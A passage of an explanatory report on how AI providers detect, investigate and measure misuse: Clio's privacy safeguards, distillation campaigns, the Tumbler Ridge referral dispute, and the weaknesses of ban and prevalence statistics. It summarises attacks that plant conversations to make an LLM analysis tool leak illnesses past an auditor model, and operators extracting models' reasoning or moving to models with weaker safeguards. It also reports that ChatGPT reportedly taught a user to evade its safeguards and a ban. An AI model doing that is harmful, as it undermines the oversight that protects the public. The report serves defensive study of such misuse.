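Clio has four privacy safeguards when Anthropic uses it for research. The model that summarises conversations leaves out identifying details, and so does the model that names clusters. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Another model audits the cluster descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small group. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

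Investigators use a different version of Clio. Safety runs omit the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms. A provider needs that link to ban an account. Anthropic's strongest privacy claims therefore do not apply when it is looking for misuse, and users depend on its limits on who may see the results. Research runs can also lead to enforcement, because Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team when they reveal violations.

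A system that sorts millions of private conversations by subject could help a government find its critics. Clio does not support analysis by location, which makes such a search harder, and Anthropic consulted civil liberties specialists while building it. But Anthropic made these choices itself and could reverse them.

### Do the summaries leak?

Even descriptions of large groups can expose individuals. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted users, they exposed planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. A minimum cluster size of 25 conversations, combined with automatic redaction, eliminated these leaks but reduced the number of published clusters by 41%. The test favoured the redaction software, which searched for strings of the kind Mehta had planted.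 The summaries also differed from Clio's, which are not supposed to quote users.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) ran a harder test, simulating an outsider who plants conversations in a local copy of Clio to make it reveal someone's illness. The copy held 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset, along with invented medical ones, and the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the copy, the attacker named the right illness for 39% of targets, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts. A more cautious attack gave an answer for only 17% of targets, but every answer was correct. With 100,000 conversations in the system and five known symptoms, the cautious attack still worked on 2% of targets.

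Across four families of models, the attack exposed an illness in 163 clusters, and the automated auditor flagged none. It gave more than half of the clusters the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness do not identify anyone. That holds only for strangers, because an acquaintance who already knows the other facts could identify the person. Anthropic had measured the auditor's accuracy at 98%, but on test examples that included more obvious private details, such as names and addresses.

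Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. An attacker would not know a study's question or dates until it was over, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Anthropic let teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. It also commissioned an audit by specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

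Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. The risk to any one user is probably low, since the experiments gave the attacker a much smaller pool than Anthropic's real traffic. But users are safe mainly because the attack takes so much work, and the auditor that should catch a leak failed to do so when there was one.

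### Formal guarantees and other providers

Differential privacy offers protection that does not depend on what an attacker knows. It limits how much one conversation can affect the published results. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of conversations that differ by a single one, *M* a method of analysis, and *E* any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

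If ε and δ are small, the results are almost equally likely with or without that conversation, so they reveal very little about it. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio, built at Google Research, that provides this guarantee. The system adds random noise when it places the cluster centres, measures the clusters and counts keywords. The model that writes the descriptions receives only common keywords from a fixed list, not the conversations.

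Annamalai and colleagues attacked this system too. With Claude models and ε set to 25, only 48% of the cautious attack's answers were correct, down from 100% against Clio. That setting gives almost no formal protection, because *e*^25 is about 72 billion. A smaller ε requires more noise, and even weak privacy settings make the descriptions cover fewer topics. Hiding every individual conversation also creates a more basic problem for investigators, who may need to find one of them.

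Other providers have built related systems to study ordinary use. According to Annamalai and colleagues, Microsoft's system for health conversations summarises and groups them much as Clio does. OpenAI's system removes personal details, sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Google's also removes personal details before it assigns categories. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) presents another Google system, in which a model sorts transcripts from the company's Recorder app inside secure hardware that releases only differentially private totals. Predefined categories make leaks less likely but, like classifiers, are unlikely to reveal a new kind of misuse.

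### What grouping misses

Rare acts are the largest gap in what clustering can detect. Suppose a provider runs Clio on 1% of its conversations. A spam network with 5,000 conversations would contribute about 50 to the sample, which may be enough to form a cluster. Someone who asks for help with a weapon in three conversations has only a 3% chance of appearing in the sample. A research run would discard a cluster that small. A safety run has no minimum cluster size, but k-means puts every conversation into some cluster, so the request might be grouped with a hundred chemistry questions under a name that describes only them. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Hierarchical summarisation could find one if it covers the right account.

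The summarising model also leaves things out. In Anthropic's manual review, most of the inaccurate summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model omitted some of the requests. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio places each conversation in only one cluster. *From Images to Tasks* (2026) measured a similar loss in conversations that include images. GPT-4o-mini labelled the abilities that users' requests required with an F1 score of 0.85 from the full conversations and 0.80 from summaries. Detecting misuse may require finer details than assigning those labels. Users can also try to mislead the summarising model, which is why Sumers and colleagues did not publish its exact instructions.

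Other errors make conversations look worse than they were. Clio's instructions slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one, so ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question about each conversation has no option for "nothing notable", harmless conversations end up in clusters that describe a problem. Investigators can discover this by reading the conversations, which outside researchers cannot do. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so cluster size is a poor measure of how common something is. Anthropic advises researchers to measure prevalence with fixed categories and to use clusters to learn what each category contains.

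## Investigating accounts, banning them and telling others

An investigator can start from a classifier's score or an odd cluster of conversations. Before closing an account, the provider's staff still have to work out what the owner was doing and whether other accounts belong to the same operation. Anthropic divides this work into six stages. Its Threat Intelligence team detects suspicious activity, investigates what the person did and how, and attributes the activity to someone if the evidence allows. It then disrupts the operation by banning the accounts, uses the findings to strengthen its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and shares them with governments, other companies or the public where relevant.

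The stages overlap. In the case of the Malaysian election platform, Anthropic found an account with its own detectors and then used the technical traces it recovered, such as web domains, to map the rest of the operation.

### Leads and attribution

Leads come from inside and outside the company.

| Source of the lead | Example |
|---|---|
| The provider's own detectors | Anthropic's systems picked out the account behind the Malaysian platform |
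| Outside researchers | A tip from All Eyes on Wagner started Anthropic's review of the Central African radio operation |
| Other companies | WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead on a Cambodian scam network |
| Public reporting | Two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, described hacking groups whose activity matched that of some ChatGPT accounts |
| Posts on social media | AI-generated posts about the Burke Institute led OpenAI to the institute's copied articles and its "sovereignty index" |

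An outside lead can give a provider reason to suspect an account whose requests look ordinary. The hackers Proofpoint and Volexity had described used ChatGPT largely to write polite emails and fix small programs, as millions of honest people do. But OpenAI found that at least one of them had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Outside researchers can also confirm a provider's suspicions, as All Eyes on Wagner did in the Central African case by independently identifying the people in the network.

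Investigators then try to work out who is behind the activity, and users often make this easy. The people running the three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location when they signed up for Claude, which is not available in Iran, but they repeatedly mentioned their employers and job titles in conversation. Their documents also included the names of the institutions they worked for. Anthropic checked these details against public sources.

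Other clues are weaker. In a case from February 2026, users wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company and asked ChatGPT for information about people in the United States. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China because they wrote in simplified Chinese characters, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. It also noted that they were active during mainland business hours, but this doesn't distinguish the mainland from Hong Kong, which is in the same time zone.

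Some investigations don't identify who is behind the accounts, but a provider can still ban them because it needs to know only that the users broke its rules. One group of ChatGPT users wrote in Korean, and their work overlapped with a campaign against South Korean embassies that the security company Trellix had described. Their language, working hours and subjects were all consistent with North Korean hackers. OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity to them, but it banned the accounts.

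Investigators can also see whom an operation helps more easily than who ordered it. Someone in rural Bangladesh used Claude to invent news that favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work, and a supporter might well have done it unasked.

### Seventy news sites and one account

In a network that Anthropic traced to the French advertising agency LKM, someone was using Claude to write articles and rewrite other journalists' work in large quantities. All the prompts specified the same output format, exact length limits and three or four internal links per article. That pattern suggests software feeding a publishing system more than a reporter asking for help, but an honest publisher might use the same software, so the pattern alone doesn't establish abuse.

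The evidence of deception came from the network's 70 or so websites, each of which looked like an independent local newsroom with its own staff. According to Anthropic, all the domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites also shared hosting infrastructure and a single deployment (one installed copy of a website's software), whose identifier tied them all to one operator's account.

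On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had changed the tone for readers in different regions. About 70 matching accounts on X shared the network's articles, along with more than 250 fake commenters, most of them created in June and July 2025.

Shared hosting proves little by itself, because one hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated customers. Near-simultaneous articles are not conclusive, because newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency often publish its text within minutes of each other. The deployment identifier is much stronger evidence, because independent newsrooms would have no reason to run their sites from one installation. The invented journalists rule out the most innocent explanation, that a single company was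 openly publishing for several markets.

| Inference | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| One operator ran the sites | Deployment identifier, hosting, registration dates and timing | Strong |
| The operator used Claude to produce articles | Anthropic's own records | Strong |
| LKM was the operator | Anthropic's attribution; it published less evidence for this than for the links between the sites | Probably right, but hard for outsiders to check |
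| A client with a stake in the Congo conflict paid | Articles that mostly supported the Congolese government; many early followers with ties to Congo | Suggestive |
| A government directed the work | None found | Unsupported |

Anthropic writes that the network changed political sides according to who was paying, but also that it could not confirm who the customers were. The changes fit a company that works for hire. They would also fit one that wanted traffic from every political camp, and the operators did design their articles to raise the sites' search rankings. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, but it counted only 318 articles on the subject among the 8,913 it found, which is under 4%. The Congo page was the network's most popular and most shared, which is better evidence of a special interest.

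Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it, built new detection based on how the network operated, and published the deployment identifier with a sample of the sites. Hosting companies and social media platforms can search their records for that identifier. Anthropic's ban only stopped the network from getting new text from Claude, because only those companies can take down the sites and the fake commenters' accounts.

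The ban also came at least eleven weeks after the clearest sign of coordination, the near-identical articles. These appeared in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards. It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the articles the day they appeared or found them later.

### Copying a model through millions of queries

Investigators could recognize the LKM articles as propaganda by reading them, but some misuse has no suspicious content. The best example is illicit distillation. Distillation is an ordinary training method in which developers collect a large model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. Anthropic calls it illicit when somebody does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission in order to copy another company's model. The requests are often programming or reasoning problems of the kind the model is meant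 to solve.

The largest campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, over 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, an average of about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds.

A busy team of programmers with coding agents could reach that rate too, so volume alone is a poor test. In the Alibaba campaign, there were two other signs, visible only across many exchanges. Software had added the same instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning in a form suitable for training. The accounts also behaved as a group. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of them, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

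Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the figures for Alibaba and Moonshot cover all three months.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
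| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals make Alibaba's campaign look more than twelve times as large as DeepSeek's, but per day it was only about twice as large.

OpenAI reported a similar campaign in September 2026, with activity going back to the first week of July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated exchanges with its models to extract the models' hidden reasoning. They did not break its encryption or reach other users' stored conversations. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the company offered no hard evidence.

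Two providers have accused Moonshot, which makes the accusation more credible. But both compete with Moonshot, and providers share information about distillation campaigns, so their conclusions may not be independent. Unlike fraud or hacking, distillation first harms the provider itself. Anthropic argues that it also puts the public at risk, because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

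The investigation also gave Anthropic data about people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, was analysing security camera footage of a single person. Anthropic could close the accounts used to relay the request, but it couldn't ban the customer, who had no account with it.

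Anthropic now tries to trace a suspicious group of accounts to the organisation behind it before acting, because banning the accounts one at a time achieves little. It has trained classifiers to recognise extraction attempts. It can also require users to verify their identity if their accounts show signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who don't verify it.

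### Warnings, bans and appeals

Most cases are much smaller and involve only the provider and one user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company usually handles suspected violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria.

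Measures milder than a ban are useful when the evidence is uncertain. Both companies sometimes send warnings. In October 2026, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if the user seemed fixated on violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

When OpenAI bans an account, it may also close the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal and supply evidence missing from the records, such as proof that a violent conversation was part of a novel, or that a group of busy accounts belongs to one legitimate company. Because OpenAI also decides the appeal, the process is a check on mistakes more than on the policy itself.

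Companies also exchange indicators, technical traces such as web domains, network addresses and account names. They can do this without sharing whole conversations, and different recipients can use different traces. For the fake dating apps, Anthropic published the domains it believed the operators controlled. It gave details of the apps' publishers directly to Apple and Google, and told other AI companies how the operators had used their models. Publishing an indicator lets anyone search for it, but also alerts the operators, who can then replace it.

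### Tumbler Ridge

A provider can also tell the police, and the decision not to do so has caused more controversy than any ban. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI confirmed to the news site BetaKit that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting without alerting the police (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*).

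The company's vice president of global policy gave its fullest explanation in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

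Some employees disagreed. They had seen possible warnings of real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. O'Leary's letter does not mention this disagreement. Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times that month.

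OpenAI had banned the shooter instead of making a referral to the police, but the shooter got back onto ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed this account, and the company found it and passed it to the police only after the shooter's name became public. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones revealed some of the shooter's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that it reportedly gave tips for avoiding another ban.

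### What changed

Under OpenAI's earlier public standard, staff could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The newer standard still requires an imminent and credible risk, but staff no longer expect the user to have discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

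She also wrote that the company had started consulting experts on its criteria "several months ago", which leaves it unclear whether the new standard was in force before the shooting. If it was, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

In the letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence. Solomon asked the company to go further and revisit messages it had flagged over the past year, and later said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him this was already under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the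 new procedures. Their assessment matters because outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claim about what it would do today, and a dangerous account is easy to recognise after an attack.

In April Altman apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. A few days later OpenAI published a general account of how it handles threats of violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* noted that the account did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

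British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that the company failed to warn the police and never delivered the reforms it promised. iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the province's attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

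OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, objects that the company gave no baseline. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

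### When to tell the police

Supporters of a lower threshold for reporting users to the police can argue that banning a dangerous person from ChatGPT doesn't make them less dangerous, and that the provider can no longer see what they are planning. The police can find out whether someone owns a gun or has threatened a classmate, but the provider usually can't, so a conversation that looks ambiguous to its staff may look urgent to an officer who knows these facts. Supporters can also argue that few people planning an attack will tell a chatbot the place and date, and that a mistaken report normally does far less harm than a missed attack.

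Owen and Hayes, who work on media and technology policy at McGill University, want Canada to bring chatbots under a revised online harms law, so that a company's duties no longer depend on its own policy. Parliament had twice failed to pass such a law.

One argument against a looser test for referrals is that it would mostly add reports about harmless people. Many people write to chatbots about violence because they are angry, frightened, ill or working on a story, and hardly any of them will attack anyone. Suppose ten users a year discuss an attack with a chatbot and then carry it out. A strict test leads to 800 referrals and identifies four of them, while a looser one leads to 8,000 referrals and identifies eight. The looser test finds four more attackers but also adds 7,196 reports about people who would have hurt nobody. These figures are invented, but the real ratio may be just as lopsided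 because attacks are so rare.

A mistaken report can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and others who hear of it may stop confiding in a chatbot, or anywhere else that keeps records. Experts consulted by BetaKit urged caution for reasons like these, weighing public safety against corporate and government surveillance. A lower threshold for reporting would also require company staff to read more private conversations. Providers operate in many countries, and a government that already uses AI to compile files on dissidents could more easily demand reports on "dangerous" users once companies reported people routinely.

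A referral also avoids the legal checks that apply when the police ask first. Officers who want a user's data normally need a legal order, and the company can refuse. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. OpenAI later reported that emergency requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026. The company made about seven times as many referrals in one quarter as it had received emergency requests in the previous six months. In most of these contacts with the police, its own staff decide whether the danger justifies overriding a user's privacy.

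The Tumbler Ridge shooting is a good reason to stop requiring that users state a target, method and time before OpenAI reports them to the police. It is a weaker reason to report everyone OpenAI bans over violence, because one missed attacker does not show how many harmless people would also be reported. No one knows whether the police could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report would need to include how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they referred to the police and what the police found to help settle the question.

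More openness would help wherever providers set the threshold for reporting. If they published their criteria and applied similar ones, users would know when a conversation might be passed to the police, and legislators could judge the criteria without waiting for another attack.

### After a ban

Many banned users return with new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects new ones, so it built detection around how the operation worked. Names and email addresses are easy to change, so it is easier to recognise a program by its pattern of requests, in this case always 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions, at least until its owner rewrites it.

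Banning an account is a poor response when the attacker is using a stolen API key. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the victim's account would punish the victim, and the attacker might switch to another stolen key. The provider has to cancel the key, warn its owner and look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

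People who misuse models can also move between companies. OpenAI linked the fake-account service that Anthropic exposed in March 2025 to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. They may have turned to Claude because OpenAI banned them, or they may have used both companies' models all along. Neither company could see the whole operation from its own records, and OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published a timely and detailed report.

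The motive for switching is clearer for Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies accused of distillation. Its researchers first tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, but the model's safeguards spoiled their results. Anthropic says they then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

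Banning an account does not stop its user from running open-weight models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own machines. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these claims.

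## How much misuse there is, and what published cases can show

OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead if a user had not used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on it. Published cases can therefore show that a kind of misuse exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. If a provider stops a thousand similar romance scams and finds a single rocket workshop, it may describe one of the scams and will probably describe the workshop, giving each about the same space in its report.

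A growing number of cases is just as hard to interpret. It could mean more misuse, more users, better detectors or more investigators. Readers would need to know the model's total usage and the share of misuse the provider caught to tell these apart, and threat reports rarely give either figure. Anthropic's finding that 0.002% of 250,000 conversations broke its election rules is an exception, but it covers one subject in one week.

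Totals of closed accounts, incidents in the news and public collections of conversations all cover far more cases than the threat reports do.

### Accounts that providers closed

Anthropic has published half-yearly totals in *Platform Security* (2025) and in three editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*, from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The number of appeals for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign that quotes Anthropic's page.

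| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse probably did not rise that much. In the first two editions, Anthropic said it was enforcing its usage policy. The 2026 editions add its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, so the total may now include someone in an unsupported country who only wanted help with homework. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so it is unclear how much of the increase this change explains. A single operation can also add thousands of bans, as happened with the nearly 5,000 distillation accounts linked to Alibaba.

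Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. That was about 11% of appeals, up from 3% in the previous six months. Neither percentage is the error rate for bans, because spammers with many spare accounts are unlikely to appeal and honest users may give up. The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them.

Anthropic publishes separate figures only for child safety. It sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching uploads to known abuse images. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. These numbers partly reflect how easy each offence is to detect, because software can recognise a known image from the file alone, but recognising grooming requires understanding a conversation.

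OpenAI's transparency page does not give a worldwide total of banned accounts. The company publishes figures for the European Union under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, but they are hard to use as a measure of misuse. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company may count several actions against one piece of content and that it files warnings under suspensions. The section on error rates in the previous year's report mentions a 42% improvement in OpenAI's moderation model on an internal test, but gives no error rate. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai.

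### Incidents in the news

News reports can reveal misuse of any company's model, including open-weight ones. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org studied 191 cases that appeared in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the cases with a tool that scans millions of social media posts, blogs and news sites, and by searching the news by hand. They then recorded the tactics and apparent goal in each case.

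The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from content or services (21%) and fraud (18%). Cyberattacks made up about 1%. These are shares of the 249 uses of a tactic recorded across the 191 cases, so a campaign that combined fake people with forged images counts twice.

The ranking depends heavily on what journalists notice. They are more likely to see a fake video of a president, which has to be public to work, than the work of a malware developer who is trying to stay hidden. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert misuse may go unreported and that the press may neglect less visible harm. They also defined misuse more broadly than a provider would, since some of their cases broke no company's rules. Most of the impersonation cases involved cloned voices or fake video, so they provide little evidence of what people ask a text chatbot to do.

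Later collections are larger but have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) draws 1,901 incidents from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Claude models screened the news reports and merged duplicates, and the researchers compared one model's coding with a person's on 100 incidents. Merging matters because famous incidents attract many articles. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported archive, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

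*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children from three such collections. It concludes that visible or alarming harms, such as sexual deepfakes, are more likely to become public than harms such as a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot.

The choice of sources can determine the result almost completely. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) includes 6,297 classified security incidents and 342 other harms. The counts differ because the security incidents come from three databases of software flaws and the other harms from one archive of news stories, not because security problems are 18 times as common.

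An entry can also cover more than a single event. *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), listed as an incident in the OECD's monitor, reports a study led by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. The study found violations in 58.7% of the custom assistants it tested.

### Public collections of conversations

Journalists rarely see private conversations, but *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million from users who agreed to their release in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users did not need an account, and the conversations came from roughly 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

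The team ran two automated tools for detecting toxic text. At least one flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The team checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Of the messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool, 88.5% were sexual.

The same tool gave very different results on other collections. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which consists of conversations that people chose to share. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from websites where people test and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that such sessions contain many hostile and explicit prompts early on. Aharon examined 13,455 publicly shared chats for the security company Knostic and found no policy violation in 99.06% of them (*99%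 of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*), but people are unlikely to share a chat in which they planned a fraud.

WildChat probably overstates how common misuse is, because a free service without accounts suits people who want to hide what they are doing. In OpenAI's random samples of its own traffic from 2022, 1.49% of the text was sexual, compared with about 5.4% of user messages in WildChat. The figures come from different years and methods, so the comparison is only rough.

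A small number of people also account for much of the activity. In WildChat, one widely copied prompt for getting around the models' restrictions appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations, found large numbers of prompts built from identical templates for tasks such as translation, which suggests that software sent them. The paper also warns that IP addresses don't reliably identify individual users.

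### Three incompatible rankings

The available evidence does not rank kinds of misuse alike.

| Evidence | Most common kind | What it overcounts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's banned accounts | Unknown; no breakdown | Operations with many accounts; possibly breaches of regional rules | Misuse that the detectors miss |
| News cases (Marchal and colleagues) | Influencing opinion, 27% | Public and alarming misuse, especially of famous people | Private or well-hidden misuse |
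| WildChat | Sexual content, 88.5% of messages flagged by OpenAI's tool | Anonymous and heavy users | Fraud, hacking and propaganda, unless the text is also toxic |

Sexual images of adults or children made up about an eighth of the tactics in Marchal and colleagues' cases, far less than sexual content's share of the flags in WildChat. This difference is weak evidence of which kinds of misuse are more common, because newspapers won't report an erotic story that nobody else reads, and toxicity detectors won't flag a scammer's polite message. Some of the flagged stories may not have been misuse, since the detectors score what a text contains, not whether it breaks a provider's policy.

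### Estimating misuse from a sample

A provider with stored conversations can estimate misuse much more directly by drawing conversations at random and having trained reviewers compare each one with the usage policy. If they read 10,000 and find 3 violations, the estimated prevalence (the base rate for that period) is 0.03%. Because the sample contains so few violations, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.006% to 0.09%. For a provider with 10 million conversations a day, that is roughly 600 to 9,000 violations a day.

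Three violations are also too few to show which kind of misuse is most common. The relative margin of error is about 1.96/√*n*, where *n* is the number of violations found. To reduce it to 10%, reviewers would need to find about 384 violations, which at this rate means reading around 1.3 million conversations.

Risk scores can reduce the amount of labeling needed to estimate how common violations are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest runs every day. The system samples risky content more often, then corrects for this by giving more weight to violations that had a smaller chance of being selected.

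Suppose a chatbot provider has a million conversations, and a classifier gives 10,000 of them high scores. Reviewers read half of those and find 100 violations. They also read 5,000 of the other 990,000 and find one violation.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 |

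The estimate is 398 violations, or about 0.04%, and half of it depends on a single conversation. If the reviewers had drawn a different one, they might have concluded that the classifier caught everything. Providers therefore have to review many low-scoring conversations too, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

Pinterest has a language model label the sampled content and checks its labels against human reviewers' labels. This costs less than a tenth as much as using only human reviewers. The team found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so the number of reports is a poor substitute for a sample.

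### Correcting a classifier's count

A provider can also start with the share of conversations that a classifier flags and correct it for known errors. Let *q* be that share, *r* the classifier's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

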